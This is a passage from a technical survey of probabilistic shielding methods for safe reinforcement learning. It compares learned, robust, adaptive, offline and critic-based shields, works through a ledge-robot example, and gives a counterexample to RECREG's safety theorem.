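Earlier methods learned a model but did not measure how wrong it might be. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with no predefined states for the safety model. After every 1,000 episodes, its algorithm forms states by merging recorded histories that seem to have the same future, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and computes a new shield.

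During training, the algorithm treats an untried action as leaving the agent where it is, so the agent remains free to explore. In the final shield, it treats an untried action as leading to failure. The optimistic assumption used in training can lead the agent into danger. If the ledge robot has often hurried but never climbed, hurrying has a risk of about 2% and climbing appears to have none. Because this shield compares each action with the safest one available, a strict enough threshold would block hurrying and leave only the climb to the trap.

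Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 slippery grid worlds with pits. In the fourth-smallest map of one type, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, half as many as unshielded agents needed. In the two largest maps of that type, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. In maps where the pits lay farther from the best route, the shield made hardly any difference. The method gives no bound on the probability of failure during or after training.

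*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to simulate a video game from its screen images. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures under the task policy. If more than about 1% of them appear to contain a failure within 30 steps, a learned backup policy takes over.

The accompanying theorem states that the simulated failure rate is accurate if, in every state, the learned distribution of next states is close enough to the true one. With the paper's settings, the two distributions' probabilities for any event may differ by at most 0.003. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the paper's sample-size bound then requires about 11 million trials of each action. The paper gives no such bound for neural networks and relies on training to make the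 difference small.

On five Atari games, the shield reduced the number of safety violations during training by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3. These figures come from a single run per game. The smallest reduction was in the racing game Enduro, where two ordinary unshielded algorithms had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the simulator, the backup policy and the safety critics all start untrained.

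In the follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe another problem, in which the task policy keeps proposing a route through a danger zone and the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot makes no progress. Penalizing the task policy for predicted violations made training more stable, but the safety argument still assumes that the backup policy has finished learning.

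### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, supplies the missing error bounds. In it, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the risk-budget shield to environments with unknown probabilities. To make up for the shortage of data, they first collect more in a simulator, where they can start from any state and try any action.

The method computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition's probability. These intervals come directly from the binomial distribution and are much narrower than Hoeffding intervals for rare events. If the model has ψ transitions and each interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability, the set of models that fit all the intervals contains the true model with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

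Since data alone cannot rule out a rare transition, the designer supplies either the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible transitions, or a lower limit p_min on the probability of every possible transition. With p_min, the method adds up the lower ends of the probability intervals for the next states it has seen. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen next state would have a probability below p_min, so the method concludes that there are none. If p_min is 0.05 and an action always leads to the same state, reaching this conclusion takes 72 samples at 95% confidence.

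As with known probabilities, the agent assigns a risk budget to each possible next state. Its current budget y must now cover the worst case:

Σ over a of ρ(a) · max over μ of [ Σ over s′ of μ(s′) · v(a, s′) ] ≤ y

where ρ(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and v(a, s′) is the budget it assigns to s′ after that action. The shield restricts the distribution ρ as a whole, not each action separately.

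The next table applies this rule to the ledge example with an overall limit of 0.05, assuming that only the risk of hurrying is unknown. The return is the robot's expected return from the base with γ = 0.9.

| Recorded crossings | Falls | 95% interval for the risk | Crossings the shield allows | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.070 | One, with probability 0.71 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.010 to 0.037 | One, then another with probability 0.38 | 8.1 |
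| 5,000 | 100 | 0.016 to 0.024 | Two, then another with probability 0.09 | 9.3 |
| Risk known exactly | | 0.02 | Two, then another with probability 0.54 | 9.9 |

With 500 recorded crossings, the true failure probability of the permitted policy is about 0.028, so the shield leaves almost half of the allowed failure probability unused. With 5,000 crossings, the permitted policy achieves most of the possible return, but the robot falls about 100 times while recording them, which is why a simulator is needed.

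By the safety theorem, if the learned set contains the true model, every policy that obeys the shield has a true failure probability of at most p. The worst case then covers the true probabilities, so the expected budget cannot rise in the real environment either, and the argument for known probabilities applies unchanged. The guarantee holds at the confidence level of the intervals, from the moment the shield is in place. If even the safest policy has a worst-case risk above p, the method cannot build a shield.

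A further theorem limits how much reward the shield costs. The agent's expected return falls short of the best safe return by at most a share ε of the whole range of possible returns, where

ε = ε_β + γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

for whichever number of steps T gives the smallest total. The proof takes the best safe policy and modifies it until the shield accepts it:

1. The modified agent follows the best policy for T steps and then switches to the safest one. Rewards after step T carry little weight, so this costs at most γ^T.
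2. Each step's learned probabilities are off by at most η, and the least failure probabilities by at most Δ. The worst-case risk of the modified policy can therefore exceed the limit by up to Tη + Δ.
3. To remove this excess, the agent sometimes follows a cautious policy instead, one whose worst-case risk is below the limit by a margin κ. The fraction in the formula is how often it has to do so.
4. The remaining term, ε_β, comes from computing the worst-case risks only approximately. More computing time reduces it, whereas reducing η and Δ takes more data.

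The bound shrinks slowly to zero as the data grow. With 5,000 recorded crossings, the bound on the ledge robot's loss of return is about 76, while the actual loss is about 0.6.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They compared robust shields with a shield computed from the exact probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as if they were exact. The six tests included Pac-Man with a safety model that left out the coins, leaving 4,624 states. The frequency-based shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the safety limit. The robust shields met the limit whenever the method could build them, and their rewards approached those of the exact shield as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the method could not build a robust shield from small samples, even with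 a limit on the failure probability as high as 0.5.

These tests are only weak evidence for the theorem. Each evaluation had 15 episodes and was repeated with three random seeds, which is too few episodes to check a limit such as 0.05 closely.

### Adaptive shielding

Many agents have no simulator that can start from any state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must collect its data while it learns its task, starting every episode from the same state. The agent knows the graph of the MDP but not the transition probabilities. By default, the algorithm recomputes the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

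The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any others whose probability is within 0.01 of that action's. The agent always has at least one allowed action, even before it has any data, but the fallback carries no guarantee. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up, as they do on the ledge.

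A pessimistic shield uses the most dangerous probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic one uses the least dangerous. In the three-outcome example above, with a limit of 0.05, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

A pessimistic shield that blocks an action for lack of data also prevents the agent from collecting that data, so the action stays blocked even if it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. At each step, with probability 0.05, it picks at random from all actions. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped looking once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

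This freedom leads to some failures. Suppose the ledge robot's shield permits only turning back in the corridor and hurrying on the ledge. Random exploration would still send the robot onto the ledge on 2.5% of its trips, and there it would sometimes fall or climb into the trap. It would fail about once every 900 trips for as long as it kept exploring.

The default intervals have no guarantee either. Each one starts wide, with the weight of 5 to 10 observations. As data are averaged in, its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the random error in the data shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After 5,000 crossings, such an interval would be about 0.002 wide, compared with 0.008 for the 95% interval in the ledge table. Brorholt and colleagues also tested Hoeffding intervals, which do have a guarantee but sometimes stayed so wide that the shield still needed its fallback.

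Shields that used single estimates without intervals could also be too strict. In one environment, an agent with such a shield almost never left the area where it started. The estimator initially treated all possible next states as equally likely, so it would estimate the ledge robot's risk of falling when it hurried at 50% before the first crossing and still at 9% after two falls in 100 crossings.

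The tests repeated each setting 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the exact probabilities. It reduced reward the most in the gravity environment, where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.4 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the shield that knew the exact probabilities, the figures were 19.9 and 4.5%, and with the adaptive shield, they were 8.3 and 3.9%.

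The time between updates had a large effect. The table gives the final policy's reward and, in brackets, its probability of an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | Avoiding an aircraft | Circling a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9 (12.9%) | −10.7 (9.7%) | 78.7 (5.4%) | −2.3 (0.0%) |
| 500 | 15.0 (10.5%) | −10.5 (11.0%) | 84.8 (4.1%) | 3.0 (1.9%) |
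| 1,000 | 14.9 (8.3%) | 5.3 (4.5%) | 57.1 (3.6%) | 8.3 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 14.8 (7.8%) | 6.2 (3.7%) | 54.4 (3.6%) | 11.0 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 14.7 (7.0%) | 6.1 (4.0%) | 57.9 (3.6%) | 12.9 (8.2%) |

In the gravity well environment, longer waits between shield updates brought more reward and usually more risk, but in the aircraft environment they made the final policy safer. The aircraft agent first finds a mediocre route and uses it often, so the model's intervals for that route become narrow and it looks safer than less explored routes. The pessimistic shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a safer one exists. An early update probably commits the agent to a route on less evidence. No waiting time was best in every environment, and each update also temporarily reduces the agent's reward because its policy has to adapt to new restrictions.

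In some cases, the shield's horizon, or how many steps ahead it looks, mattered even more. When Brorholt and colleagues extended the horizon from 6 steps to 200 in the gravity well environment, unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2. In another environment, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a risk of slipping. With horizons of up to 75 steps, it took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while horizons of 100 steps or more eliminated unsafe episodes.

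Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the required safety, but they have not tested this.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

The adaptive shield builds on one from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026), which was designed for an agent that cannot explore. The agent learns only from a dataset of past runs, such as hospital records or the logs of an existing controller. Learning causes no failures, but the agent cannot try actions to fill gaps in the data.

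Where data are scarce, the method falls back on the baseline policy, the one that produced the dataset:

1. It builds an interval MDP with Hoeffding intervals and blocks every action whose worst-case risk is too high.
2. It removes the blocked actions from the baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones.
3. It improves this policy, but only where the dataset contains enough examples of a permitted action. Everywhere else, the agent does what the modified baseline would do.

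The middle step matters because the ordinary version of this method assumes that the baseline is safe. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence, every permitted action leaves the agent able to keep its failure probability within the threshold. They don't prove that the policy's total risk stays within that threshold, because this shield also ignores past risks.

The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the test, which is rarely true with small datasets. In one test environment, a slippery 8 by 8 grid with up to 768 transitions, narrowing every interval to within 0.1 of the estimate at the 90% confidence used in the experiments would take about 480 examples of each action in each state. Where no action passes, the method permits the one that comes closest and any others almost as good, and the guarantee no longer applies.

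The shield was still useful in practice. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks and compared two learning methods with and without the shield. The shielded versions did better with small datasets and about equally well with large ones. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In the slippery grid, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

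More data sometimes made the shielded baseline perform worse. As the intervals narrowed, the worst-case risks of some actions fell below the fixed threshold, so the shield allowed them and the baseline policy started to use them again. A threshold of 0.2 may permit only actions with a true risk far below 0.2 when the dataset is small, but actions with a true risk close to 0.2 when it is large. A designer who sets the threshold by how the shield behaves on little data may therefore end up with a riskier policy as more data arrives.

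## Shields built on a learned estimate of failure cost

The shields described so far compute risk from transition probabilities, either known or estimated. An agent that steers by camera images can't list its states or count the transitions between them, but it can learn the risk of each action directly, as Q-learning learns expected reward. The learned function, called a safety critic, takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the probability, or the discounted cost, of failing later.

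### Training a safety critic

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, so a safety critic has to assume some later behaviour. If the agent will follow a backup policy μ, the discounted failure cost of an action satisfies

Q(s, a) = γ · expected value of [ 1 if s′ is a failure state, otherwise Q(s′, μ(s′)) ]

After each transition, the learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards γ if the agent failed, and towards γ · Q(s′, μ(s′)) if it did not. The agent does not have to follow the backup policy μ while it collects data, because the update only uses μ's choice of action in s′. If the designer has no backup policy, the learner can instead use the action with the lowest estimate in s′, and the critic then learns the failure cost of the safest policy.

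The table gives the exact values for the ledge example with γ = 0.99, under two assumptions about later behaviour. The cautious robot hurries if it is on the ledge and otherwise turns back on every trip.

| Action | Cautious afterwards | Crosses on every trip afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: turn back | 0 | 0.391 |
| Corridor: go on | 0.0196 | 0.399 |
| Ledge: hurry | 0.0198 | 0.403 |
| Ledge: climb | 0.970 | 0.970 |

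A shield that blocks any action with an estimated cost above 0.05 would let the robot cross if it used the first critic. With the second critic, it would block every action. Even turning back, which is harmless in itself, would be blocked because many more crossings follow it.

The critic must estimate small failure costs accurately from little data. Until the robot first falls, the critic has no evidence that hurrying has a failure cost above zero. The backup policy adds a bias by picking the action with the lowest estimate. If three actions all have a true cost of 0.02 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest estimate is about 0.012 on average. The backup policy therefore tends to choose actions whose danger the critic has underestimated.

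### Filters and objectives

The simplest way to use a critic is as a filter. Before each action, the shield checks the critic's estimate of failure cost. If the estimate is above a threshold, the backup policy acts instead.

ShieldPPO, from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), is an early alternative that doesn't estimate failure cost. It records the combinations of state and action that have caused a catastrophe and blocks them from then on. Several agents can share the record, so one agent's mistake protects the others. This suits environments where an action is either always or never catastrophic. On the ledge, the shield would block hurrying after the robot's first fall, leaving only the climb that leads to the trap. A critic avoids this error because its updates pass the danger of the trap back to the action that leads there.

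The other main approach adds the critic to the policy's training objective. Lagrangian methods, for example, weight the failure cost by an adjustable multiplier λ. The trained policy can then run without a shield or backup policy, but nothing stops it from taking a fatal action during training.

The ledge example shows why it is hard to settle on a value for λ. With γ = 0.99, the best policy when λ is below about 122 is to cross on every trip, which has a failure cost of 0.395. Above 122, the best policy never crosses. If the limit on the failure cost is 0.05, the robot should cross on about 5.5% of its trips, but that policy is optimal only at the exact λ where always crossing and never crossing are equally good. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ will tend to swing between too much risk and none. Goodall and Belardinelli saw a similar sensitivity in a grid world, where an agent with a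 fixed λ stopped earning any reward after they added a cost meant to speed up learning.

Massiani and colleagues' *Viability of Future Actions* combines a penalty for failure with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. The bonus makes states with many safe actions more valuable. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff edge where three of its four moves are safe. If it avoids the fatal move, its entropy there is at most ln 3, or 1.10, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, on open ground. With a bonus of 1 per unit of entropy, the most it can earn per step is 0.29 lower along the edge, so it will take a detour if the extra bonus outweighs the other reward it loses. Farther from the edge, a gust of wind that changes one of its moves is less likely to be fatal.

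The method needs only an ordinary learning algorithm, and raising the penalty brings its result as close as desired to that of a strict constraint. But the best policy for such an objective gives every action some probability, which shrinks exponentially as the action's value falls. If the fatal move is worth 10 less than each of the others, the agent takes it about once in 66,000 visits to the edge, so an agent that returns there forever will eventually take it.

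### Comparing each action with the backup policy

Wagener and colleagues use the critic as a filter in their algorithm SAILR, but they limit how much worse an action may be than the backup policy, not its cost as such. The backup policy takes over if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q(s, μ) is the estimated cost of letting the backup policy act, and η is a threshold. The difference is the action's advantage. In the trap, an absolute limit of 0.05 would put the backup policy in charge permanently, although it can do nothing to help. The advantage rule leaves the agent free to act there, because no action is worse than any other.

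Suppose the critic's error is at most Δ for every state and action. The results of Wagener and colleagues then combine into the bound

J(shielded agent) ≤ J(backup policy) + (η + 2Δ) / (1 − γ)

The argument follows the critic's estimate as the agent moves:

1. Let V(s) be the estimated cost of following the backup policy from s, with V = 1 on entering failure. If the critic is exact, Q(s, a) equals γ times the average of V over the next states.
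2. The shield lets the task policy act only if Q(s, a) is at most V(s) + η. Otherwise the backup policy acts, and its actions have an average cost of V(s). In both cases, the average of γV(s′) is at most V(s) + η.
3. The expected value of γᵗV(sₜ) therefore rises by at most γᵗη at step t. Over all steps, the total rise is at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η / (1 − γ).
4. An agent that fails at step T ends with γ^T · 1, and V is never negative elsewhere. So J is at most V(s₀) + η / (1 − γ), where V(s₀) is the backup policy's own cost.
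5. An inexact critic can break the equation in step 1 by up to Δ for Q(s, a) and γΔ for V(s′), at every step. The starting value V(s₀) can be off by another Δ. Together these errors add 2Δ / (1 − γ).

The backup policy only has to be safe when run from the starting state. The bound also holds for any task policy, however badly trained.

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99, so keeping the added failure cost to 0.01 requires η + 2Δ to be at most 0.0001. A better proof could not remove this factor, because an agent can come close to the bound. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a perfectly safe action and one that fails with probability 0.0001. With an exact critic and η = 0.0001, the shield never intervenes. If the agent always takes the risky action, J = 0.0098, while the bound is 0.01.

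The bound is looser for larger risks. In the ledge example, η = 0.02 allows every crossing, which gives J = 0.395 against a bound of 2. With η = 0.01, the shield blocks every crossing and J is 0. But if the critic underestimates the cost of continuing by 0.01, the estimate falls to 0.0096, the shield allows every crossing, and J is 0.395 again. The rule does not take earlier crossings into account, so no value of η lets the robot cross twice and then stop.

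The designer can improve the critic by using several backup policies and taking the lowest of their estimates, which Wagener and colleagues show does not increase the error term in step 5. A designer with an exact model can also plan k steps ahead before consulting the critic, which multiplies that term by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, halving the term takes 69 steps. Among all rules that keep the starting cost at its minimum and use η = 0, the critic of the safest possible policy gives the agent the most room to explore.

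SAILR also trains the task policy to work without the shield. Whenever the backup policy takes over, SAILR records the end of the episode and a reward of −1 in the training data, so the agent learns to stop proposing actions that the shield would block. If ordinary rewards are never negative, even a tiny penalty would make the best policy avoid these actions, because the episode ends before the agent can collect any reward from them. The ledge robot needed a penalty of 161 with γ = 0.9 because it still collected its reward on 98% of crossings and received the penalty only on the rest.

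Removing the shield after training weakens the guarantee. The bound on J grows by ε, the amount by which the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible in the modified environment. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100, so a policy within 1% of that maximum may have ε = 1. A penalty larger than 1 reduces the added term in proportion. The agent also loses reward if the best policy would often trigger the shield, as it would on the ledge with η = 0.01.

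Wagener and colleagues combined SAILR with the standard algorithm PPO and compared the combination with several safe learning methods in simulated robotics tasks. The combination had only a small fraction of the other methods' unsafe training runs, and its final policies performed competitively without the shield.

### A cost budget without a model

A shield with a budget can allow two crossings and block a third. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent can divide its budget among the possible next states. *ProSh* does not need those probabilities because it uses a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s.

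In a state with budget b, the agent assigns an amount y(a) to each action it might take. The shield requires

Σ over a of π(a | s) · y(a) ≤ b  and  y(a) ≥ Q(s, a)

so the average amount must fit the budget, and each amount must cover the action's estimated cost. If action a then leads to s′, the new budget is

b′ = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + (y(a) − Q(s, a)) / γ

The first term covers the unavoidable cost from s′. The second carries over the unspent surplus, which grows by a factor of 1/γ because later costs count for less. (The paper stores γ times b, which does not change the rule.)

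If the estimated failure cost of the agent's plan exceeds the budget b, the shield mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the average estimated cost down to b. If even the safest action has an estimated cost above b, the agent always takes that action.

In the ledge example with γ = 0.99, an exact critic and a starting budget of 0.05, the robot can cross on its first two trips. When it reaches the corridor for the third time, its budget is 0.0126 and the failure cost of going on is 0.0196, so the shield lets it go on with probability 0.64. If it turns back, its budget grows by 1% per step, and after 22 safe laps the shield is certain to let it cross again. The robot can keep crossing at long intervals forever. Its discounted failure cost stays below 0.05, but it is certain to fall eventually.

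The surplus is the same whichever next state occurs, so the rule needs no transition probabilities, but the agent can't save its budget for the next states where taking a risk would gain the most reward. In the example with a coin toss and two rooms, an agent with a budget of 0.5 has about 0.5 left in either room. It can press the harmful button with a probability of about one half in each room, but it can't always press it in one room and never in the other. The proof that the best shielded policy loses no reward therefore covers only deterministic environments.

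The safety theorem in *ProSh* states that, if the critic's error is at most Δ everywhere, the expected discounted cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ)

As with SAILR, each step can add an error at the current state and another at the next. With γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.01 gives a slack of 2, which is useless because the failure cost cannot exceed 1. Reducing the slack to 0.01 requires an error of about 0.00005. A later remark in the paper gives a smaller slack, γΔ / (1 − γ), which would be 0.99 for an error of 0.01 and would fall to 0.01 at an error of about 0.0001. The published proof supports only the larger slack, but a useful bound requires a very accurate critic in either case. Even for a risk that appears within one step, ruling out a failure probability above 0.00005 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 failure-free trials of each action in each state.

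The theorem uses the largest error over all states and actions. A neural network may be accurate where the agent has been and very inaccurate elsewhere, and the largest error cannot be determined from training. The paper suggests starting with less than the permitted budget to make up for errors, but no starting budget is small enough to offset a slack of 2.

The bound also does not cover how the paper's implementation for continuous actions explores. The paper proves the bound for agents that have a small probability of replacing each shielded action with a different one, but this implementation adds Gaussian noise to every action after the shield has approved it.

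The experiments used six simulated robot tasks from a standard benchmark, with three training runs each. Every step above a speed limit or inside a forbidden zone added 1 to the failure cost, and the limit on the total was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the other two. Failure was not permanent, so an agent could break the rule several times per episode and still count as safe.

| Tasks | Cost of the *ProSh* agent | Comparison with other methods |
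|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | Below the limit throughout training | More reward than the three on-policy rivals in running, less than one of them in hopping |
| Driving in a circle, two robots | Below the limit after a brief initial period | Only one rival, PPO-Saute, also stayed safe, and it earned less |
| Reaching goals, two robots | Near the limit, with some violations | Less reward than CPO and FOCOPS but fewer violations |

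PPO-Saute, which tracks the remaining budget within each episode, was the safest method in the goal tasks but earned almost no reward there. The results suggest that the budget rule works much better than its bound implies. The paper reports costs and rewards but not the critic's error, so the results can't show how close the bound comes to being useful. The tests used a discount factor of 0.995, which makes the slack 400 times the error. An error of 0.025 would therefore raise the bound to 20, twice the limit of 10.

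### RECREG

Discounted bounds do not establish how likely an agent is to ever fail, and Goodall and Belardinelli designed RECREG to limit that probability directly. It applies to any safety rule that an automaton can track. The agent simultaneously learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy that uses eventual discounting to minimise the probability of ever failing.

At step t, the shield lets the task policy take action a if

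P(ever failing, if the agent takes a now and follows the backup policy afterwards) < εₜ

and otherwise the backup policy acts. The designer chooses limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … that add up to at most ε, the total failure probability. For an episode of T steps, each limit can be ε/T. For an unlimited run, the paper suggests

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

In the ledge example with ε = 0.05, this schedule allows a risk of 0.0304 at step 0, when the robot is at the base and has no risky action available. At step 1 the robot reaches the corridor, where the limit is 0.0076. Continuing has a risk of 0.02, so the shield blocks it. Every later limit is smaller, so the robot never crosses, although two crossings would fit within the total of 0.05.

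RECREG has three versions, for three levels of prior knowledge:

- **Exact:** the designer knows the transition probabilities, and the algorithm computes the risks before training starts.
- **Model-based:** the agent estimates the probabilities from its own transitions and computes the risks from the estimates.
- **Model-free:** the agent learns a safety critic for each number of remaining steps. The critic for 20 steps learns from the one for 19, and so on, so it needs no discount factor.

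The second and third versions look only H* steps ahead, on the assumption that any action with too high an eventual risk already reaches the limit εₜ within those steps. This assumption is reasonable for a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop in time, but it fails when risk accumulates slowly. In the loop with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step, for example, the risk within 20 steps is only 0.00002. Detecting the risk with a limit of 0.0076 would require an H* of about 7,600. The experiments with small state spaces used horizons of 2 to 20 steps.

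The guarantee for the model-based version also needs the agent to visit every state and action at least of the order of

(H*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the tolerated chance of a bad estimate, and ε′ must be smaller than εₜ. With the constants from the proof, H* = 2, ε′ = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the ledge robot needs about 2.8 million visits to each pair. That is enough for the limit at step 1. By step 100, the limit has fallen to 0.000003 and the requirement has risen to about 8 trillion. Since the limits shrink to zero, no finite amount of data satisfies the theorem for an unlimited run.

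RECREG and its closest predecessor, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), both have a task policy and a backup policy. One of the two main differences between them is what the critic estimates. As Goodall and Belardinelli describe it, Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the combined agent, including the task policy's later actions. A reckless task policy can therefore make harmless actions look dangerous, so that the shield blocks more than it has to, as the second column of the critic table shows. RECREG's critic assumes that the backup policy takes over, so its estimates do not depend on the task policy.

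RECREG also differs from Recovery RL in how the task policy learns from blocked actions. Recovery RL treats the proposed action as if the agent had carried it out, so a blocked proposal gets credit for whatever the backup policy achieved. RECREG gives blocked proposals a value of zero. Rewards are never negative in its theory, so the task policy gains nothing by choosing a blocked action over a permitted one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, in all three versions, the task policy's values converge to the best achievable under the shield's restrictions. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including fatal actions. It therefore does not guarantee safety early in training, when the model-free and model-based versions have little information about the risks.

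### A missing term in RECREG's safety theorem

By RECREG's first theorem, the shielded agent fails with probability at most ε if the backup policy has a failure probability below ε from the start and the limits εₜ add up to at most ε.

A small example contradicts this. Let ε = 0.05, with the limits from the schedule above.

1. In the starting state there is only one action, which fails with probability 0.049. This exceeds the limit of 0.0304, so the backup policy acts, but it has to take the same action. Its failure probability from the start is 0.049, which satisfies the theorem's condition.
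2. If the agent survives, it reaches a state where the backup policy is perfectly safe and the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.007. The limit is now 0.0076, so the shield allows it.
3. After that, the agent stays safe forever.

The total failure probability is 0.049 + 0.951 × 0.007, or about 0.056, which is above 0.05.

The proof in the appendix splits the risk at the last step t at which the task policy acts. It bounds the risk from then on by εₜ and the risk of each earlier step i by εᵢ. The second bound is wrong for steps at which the backup policy acted, because that policy's own risk can exceed εᵢ. No condition in the theorem or the proof excludes the example.

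The repair is to add the backup policy's own risk. Let p(s) be the probability that the backup policy fails from s. When the backup policy acts, the average of p over the next states equals p(s). When the task policy acts, the average is below εₜ. In either case, it is at most p(s) + εₜ, so

P(ever failing) ≤ p(s₀) + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

The limits must therefore add up to at most ε − p(s₀), not ε. In the example, this leaves 0.001, so the limit at the second state falls to 0.00015 and the shield blocks the task policy's action. Under the theorem's original conditions, the true bound is 2ε. If the backup policy is perfectly safe from the start, as on the ledge, the theorem is correct as stated.

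### The limits used in practice

Fixed schedules leave most of the permitted risk unused, so Goodall and Belardinelli use a different rule in practice. The agent starts with a limit of ε. After each step, it subtracts only the probability of failing at that step and adjusts the remainder to account for having survived. On the ledge with ε = 0.05, the limit falls to 0.0306 after one crossing and 0.0108 after two, so the robot may cross twice, as with the known-model budget shield.

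These limits add up to far more than ε, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the rule can exceed the overall limit. Suppose a harmless first step leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, every action fails with probability 0.08. In the second, the backup policy is safe, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the backup policy's risk from the start is 0.04, which is within the limit. The first step carries no immediate risk, so the limit remains 0.05 and the shield allows the task policy's action. The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, which exceeds ε. The rule lets the agent use up to the whole limit in the second state without reserving any of it for the risk in the first. The known-model budget shield avoids this by dividing the budget among the next states.

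Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version of RECREG with that budget shield on four tasks. RECREG got more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. They attribute this to the agent's simpler choices, since it doesn't have to choose a budget for every possible next state. In the media streaming task, where a buffer of data packets must not run empty, RECREG's measured safety probability was 0.951, below the required 0.96, while the budget shield reached 0.990. The standard error was 0.009, so RECREG's shortfall could be chance. It could also be a real violation of the kind in the two-state example, since the exact version has no estimation errors that could explain it.

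The next table covers the two versions that learn. Each entry gives the average return over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs, with the measured safety probability in brackets. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method.

| Task | Required safety | Model-free | Model-based | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.7 (0.961) | −22.9 (0.985) | −25.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge, first map | 0.95 | 1.00 (0.998) | 1.00 (0.998) | 0.00 (0.959) |
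| Bridge, second map | 0.99 | 0.67 (0.995) | 0.68 (0.985) | 0.69 (0.979) |
| Small bomb grid, rule 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 (0.996) | 0.71 (0.980) | 1.00 (0.974) |
| Small bomb grid, rule 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.996) | 0.89 (0.993) | 1.00 (0.945) |
| Large bomb grid, rule 1 | 0.99 | 21.4 (0.980) | 18.5 (0.986) | 21.4 (0.938) |
| Large bomb grid, rule 2 | 0.99 | 22.0 (0.978) | 24.9 (0.967) | 22.7 (0.942) |
| Large bomb grid, rule 3 | 0.99 | 26.5 (0.979) | 23.2 (0.996) | 19.1 (0.968) |
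| Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.91 (0.894) | 0.06 (0.984) | 0.98 (0.891) |

By these figures, each version falls short of the requirement on four of the nine tasks, though some of the gaps are within the standard error. Goodall and Belardinelli nevertheless conclude that both versions meet it in almost all cases. The paper's description of the large bomb grid gives the requirement as 0.975, and only one of the six results there misses it. The clearest failure is in Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states, where the model-free agent broke the rule in about 11% of episodes and the limit was 1%. The model-based agent came much closer to the limit but collected almost no reward.

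None of these agents had nearly as much data as the theory requires. In media streaming, the smallest of the nine tasks, the proof requires about 5 billion visits to each state-action pair with the paper's settings, but the agents finished reducing their exploration rate after 250,000 steps in total. Because the automaton's rules are known, the agents could learn more from each step by working out what the transition would have meant in every other automaton state. Without this, the model-free version learned slowly in the large bomb grid and had a low safety probability. Checking risks with a learned model also takes time. In Pac-Man, the version that simulates 10,000 futures before each action ran at about 27 steps per second, compared with 2,600 for the model-free version.

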